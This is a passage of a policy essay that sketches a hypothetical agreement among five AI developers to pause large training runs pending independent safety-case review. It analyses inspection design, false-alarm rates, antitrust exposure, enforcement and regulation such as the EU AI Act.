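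By November, Amodei was asking for a federal law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but wanted developers to assess risks, admit auditors and evaluators, and observe speed limits. His plan would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios story). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety work. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

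*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, sets out the most developed scheme for linking one developer's conduct to another's. A developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its research. The other developers would be told and would pause similar work until adequate safeguards were in place. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers all agree to pause if any model fails.

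None of these proposals is a complete contract. The hypothetical one below borrows from them where it can.

### Five developers and one promise

Five developers each promise not to start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP until independent reviewers have accepted a safety case for it. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* puts current frontier training runs at about 10²⁷ FLOP, so the threshold is about a tenth of that.

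| Clause | Term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The developer declares each covered run to the inspector and files its safety case 30 days before the start | Daley's advance declarations and Amodei's call for risk assessments before training; the 30 days are invented |
| Common inspector | One body examines all five developers; dismissing it takes four votes | Alaga and Schuett's single auditor; the vote is invented |
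| Equal access | The inspector sees what senior risk staff can see, on the same terms at all five | AI Evaluator Forum; the identical terms are invented |
| Report to the others | "Kept", "broken" or "could not determine" | Coe and Vaynman's third party; the three verdicts are invented |
| Urgent visits | Any member may request one; inspectors enter within 24 hours | The Chemical Weapons Convention; the deadline is invented |
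| Refusal | The host has 72 hours to settle the question another way, and may start no covered run until it does | Managed access; the ban on new runs is invented |
| Appeal | Three outside experts rule within ten days, and the disputed run stops meanwhile | Invented |
| New members | Any developer may join on the same terms | Invented |
| Exit | 90 days' notice, with no new covered run in that time | The notice period in the NPT; the ban on new runs is invented |

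### Declarations and the inspector's job

The inspector checks only whether reviewers accepted a safety case before the run began. The reviewers decide whether the model is safe, and the agreement's weakness is that they might accept anything. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a company could not game. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California law and another that it means seriously. To make gaming harder, the inspector would assign reviewers at random from an agreed list and pay them from a common fund, as the regulator did with auditors in Gujarat.

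The inspector also has to look for undeclared runs by accounting for how each developer's chips are used, and the same threshold is much harder to enforce at a large developer. At the speed assumed earlier, 200,000 chips can perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter. An undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up 16 per cent of that, so the inspector can rule one out by accounting for a little more than 84 per cent of the chips' time. With a million chips, the same run would take up only 3 per cent, so the inspector must account for 97 per cent. When a run continues from a saved checkpoint, its total must include the compute already spent on that checkpoint, or a developer could split one large run into ten small ones.

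A shared inspector would hold the secrets of all five companies. Developers have already discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would rule out this clause. As a compromise, each on-site team could work at only one company, while a small central group reads the teams' findings, but not the evidence, to check that they apply the same standard. The inspector's funding also matters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* complains that METR has received funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Any private inspector will attract complaints like these, but they would be harder to make against one that all five developers fund and no single developer can dismiss.

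### Verdicts and visits

Rivals learn almost nothing about a developer's plans from the three verdicts. They do not learn when a run starts, how large it is or what the safety case contains. The "could not determine" verdict exists so that an inspector with incomplete logs does not have to accuse or clear a developer.

A violator would aim for a verdict of "could not determine", so that verdict must have consequences. Suppose 5 per cent of developers are in breach, and inspectors cannot reach a conclusion about 60 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of honest developers. One "could not determine" then raises the chance of a breach from 5 to 24 per cent, which justifies another look. Two in a row would raise it to 65 per cent if their causes were unrelated, but often they won't be, because an honest developer with a badly designed logging system will get the same verdict every quarter. The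 inspector should therefore give each developer a deadline for fixing whatever caused the doubt, and treat a missed deadline as a refusal of access.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must publicly accuse another to request a challenge inspection, and no state has ever requested one. Under this agreement, members send requests to the inspector, who conceals who made them. Institutional inspectors already handle most of the challenge inspections in the treaty data that Chennery and colleagues counted. If the inspector also makes ten random visits a year to the five developers, and members request two, only one visit in six follows an accusation, so a visit by itself does not damage a developer's reputation.

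A disputed run has to stop during the ten-day appeal because 100,000 chips could complete about a third of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in that time. The developer can use the chips for smaller jobs in the meantime, so an unjustified stop delays the run but does not leave the data centre idle. The exit clause likewise bans new runs during the 90-day notice period, because a developer could otherwise finish three forbidden runs before it left.

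### False alarms

If each of the five developers has a 95 per cent chance of complying for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all five comply is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each developer would need about a 99 per cent chance of complying.

Real developers would not act independently, because they face the same competition and the same investors, and one breach may provoke others. In the extreme case where all five always do the same thing, the chance of any breach would be 5 per cent rather than 23 per cent, but every breach would involve all five developers.

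The inspectors will also make mistakes. If they visit each of the five developers every quarter, they will carry out 20 inspections a year. With a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent. Over three years it is 70 per cent. An agreement that released every developer from its obligations after a single alarm would probably end by mistake within three years, even if all five complied.

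A single alarm is also more likely to be wrong than right. A 5 per cent chance of a breach per year is about 1.3 per cent per quarter. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of breaches, the chance that an alarm reflects a real breach is only 34 per cent. If a second team with the same error rates, working from different evidence, also raises an alarm, that chance rises to about 95 per cent. Requiring both alarms would cut the chance of a false finding to less than 1 per cent a year, but inspectors would then confirm only 64 per cent of breaches.

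A second inspection team should arrive within a week of an alarm. If that team confirms the breach, the verdict is "broken" and the offender has to stop the run. The other four developers stay bound by the agreement while it does so. They should be free to start similar runs only if the offender has not stopped after another week, and even then only with accepted safety cases. Some developers would find two weeks too long, since a run on 100,000 chips would be half finished by then. A site with a million chips could complete the same run in three days, so the inspector would need live readings from the largest sites and the power to order a temporary stop at the first alarm.

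False alarms cause a different problem in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, where a failed test makes every developer pause. Twenty tests a year with the same 2 per cent error rate would give a one-in-three chance of at least one needless industry-wide pause. Developers might accept that risk if the pauses were short.

### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. American courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and that a safety argument would then probably fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from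 a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members on the grounds that cheap engineering endangers the public.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Elon Musk's xAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk and went ahead. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The filing doesn't prove the allegations, but any developers that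 signed the five-party agreement could expect a similar lawsuit.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also reject an exemption, although many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

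Sharing information about threats carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the American antitrust agencies that sharing technical details of cyberattacks was unlikely to raise concerns. Release dates, training budgets and the pace of innovation are closer to what competitors may not agree on. Miller is more hopeful in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* and thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over waivers suggests.

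Some of the example's terms would help defend the agreement in court. Each developer decides when to train and how large a model to build, as long as it has an accepted safety case. The verdicts don't reveal commercial plans to rivals, and the open membership clause makes it harder to argue that the agreement is meant to exclude anyone. But the promise still stops some training runs that would otherwise go ahead, and a judge might rule against the agreement for that reason alone.

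The developers could ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters in July 2026, but in August it withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter also would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers, from suing. A statute that required the safety cases would protect the developers far better, because they would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with one another.

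### Developers outside the agreement

If five developers sign the agreement, a sixth can still train whatever it likes. The five cannot safely punish it, because jointly refusing to sell to it or to its customers would make them look much more like a cartel.

It would be better to bring a sixth developer into a five-member agreement, even though a larger group is more likely to contain a violator. If each member has a 95 per cent chance of complying, adding the sixth lowers the chance that all comply from 77 to 74 per cent. But if the sixth developer would certainly start a forbidden run as an outsider, bringing it in raises the chance that nobody starts one from zero to 74 per cent.

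A smaller developer may not want to join. Critics say that large developers want rules because smaller rivals will struggle to follow them. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a classic attempt to raise rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a constraint and then asks governments to impose it on competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, makes a similar charge, citing fixed costs that "big labs can absorb". He alleges that Anthropic's lobbyists want the law to apply from 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute that OhmyNews says frontier models use.

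This objection justifies setting a high threshold, but not abandoning thresholds altogether. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, and a company that can afford that can also afford a safety review. At 10²⁵ FLOP the run costs $14 million, and the rule would start to cover start-ups. Sacks also worries that small firms that adapt somebody else's freely available model might inherit all of its obligations. An agreement could count only the compute that such a firm adds, but a little extra training can remove a powerful open model's safeguards, and a rule about large training runs will not cover this.

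Foreign developers are even harder to deal with than American start-ups, which can expect American law to cover them eventually. Amodei leaves developers in China to governments in the last step of his plan, and the five-party agreement would have to do the same. The agreement could let members vote for a higher threshold if an outsider overtakes them, but each member would then have an incentive to exaggerate what outsiders can do.

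### Work that inspectors may not see

Some developers also work for armed forces and intelligence agencies. An inspector without the right clearance cannot enter a classified data centre, and a developer may not be allowed to reveal that one exists. If the agreement exempts such sites, a developer could do forbidden training there.

Nuclear inspections have a similar gap. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, but the state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on chips at closed sites. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 19 months on 5,000 chips, so a developer with no more than that number at closed sites could not finish a covered run there before the parties renegotiated the agreement. Government auditors with clearance could confirm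 the number of chips and tell the inspector only that it is below the limit.

The other developers would have to trust the government's word, and the government may be the customer that wants the run. If it refuses to confirm the number, the verdict should be "could not determine", even though the developer has done nothing wrong. The agreement could then accept only a weaker promise from that developer, covering its commercial sites, and the other developers would have to decide whether that promise was worth anything to them. It probably would be if the developer's largest clusters are commercial.

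### What could make the terms binding

To deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the gain. If a secret training run would earn a developer $2 billion by getting it to market first, and inspectors would catch such a run 80 per cent of the time, the penalty must be more than $2.5 billion.

The developers could write a fixed payment for violations into their contract, but American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms meant to punish. The payment has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss a violation causes, and it is hard to estimate what the other developers lose when one trains a model earlier than agreed. Courts also won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, so a developer sued for cheating might argue in its defense that the agreement was illegal.

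Publicity is easier to arrange but works only when outsiders can check the facts. It would help if a neutral inspector announced the verdict. Investors may not care, however. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced its training delay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. For a listed company, publicity can have indirect legal force. If the company falsely tells shareholders that it has kept the agreement, they can sue over that statement, so their claim doesn't depend on the contract between the developers.

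Insurers could charge a developer more, or refuse cover, after a bad verdict. This suits ordinary accidents, which insurers know how to price. It works poorly for the worst catastrophes, because they could bankrupt the insurer before it paid for all the damage, and premiums would not reflect the full harm. It also would not affect a developer rich enough to go without insurance.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors inside banks have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to providing such backing for the supervision of AI models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents,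 test the model directly or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, less than the $2.5 billion in the example. The Commission can also order a model withdrawn from the European market, which might cost the company more than the fine. But the Act applies to models that developers offer in the EU, and it does not require approval before training. If a developer trained a model in America and used it only for its own research, it would be unclear whether the Commission's powers applied. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

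Some American states already require part of this. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would not deter a developer with $2 billion to gain. An audit requirement like the one in Illinois adds an outside check, but it would help the other developers only if they learned the result. Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum states may exceed and leaves developers liable in court even if they comply with it.

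### Can voluntary terms do the job?

The main arguments for relying on voluntary terms for now are speed and experience. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws. By contrast, the signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Nobody has yet run a common inspector for AI developers, and the first set of rules will contain mistakes. Five companies can correct mistakes in a contract in a month, whereas a bad statute may last for years. An agreement among the handful of companies that train most of the largest models would also have wide coverage.

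Those who think only states can enforce such terms have the stronger argument about what happens under pressure. A private inspector cannot search a building that a developer says does not exist, compel an employee to testify, or use a government's intelligence. It also has no authority over a developer that never signed. A member that expects a decisive lead can give notice and leave, and the most the others can do is leave too. Amodei, who has more reason than most to defend voluntary action, wrote in his November essay that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Mowshowitz's finding that developers have so far given evaluators less access than they promised also supports this view.

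A voluntary agreement may also delay the law that would make it effective. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, suggests that Amodei's evaluator pledge could last partly because it might discourage legislators from regulating the developers. Companies would then have a reason to maintain a weak pledge as long as it satisfied Congress.

The five-party agreement is worth trying as a test of the inspector, if antitrust officials will tolerate it. A year of inspections would replace the invented figures of 2 and 80 per cent with measured error rates, and would show whether developers admit the inspector when a visit is inconvenient. Nobody should use the agreement to justify leaving a dangerous training run to the developers' own judgement. To make that less likely, the agreement could expire after twelve months, and Congress could receive the inspector's error rates and a list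 of every refusal before the developers decide whether to renew it.
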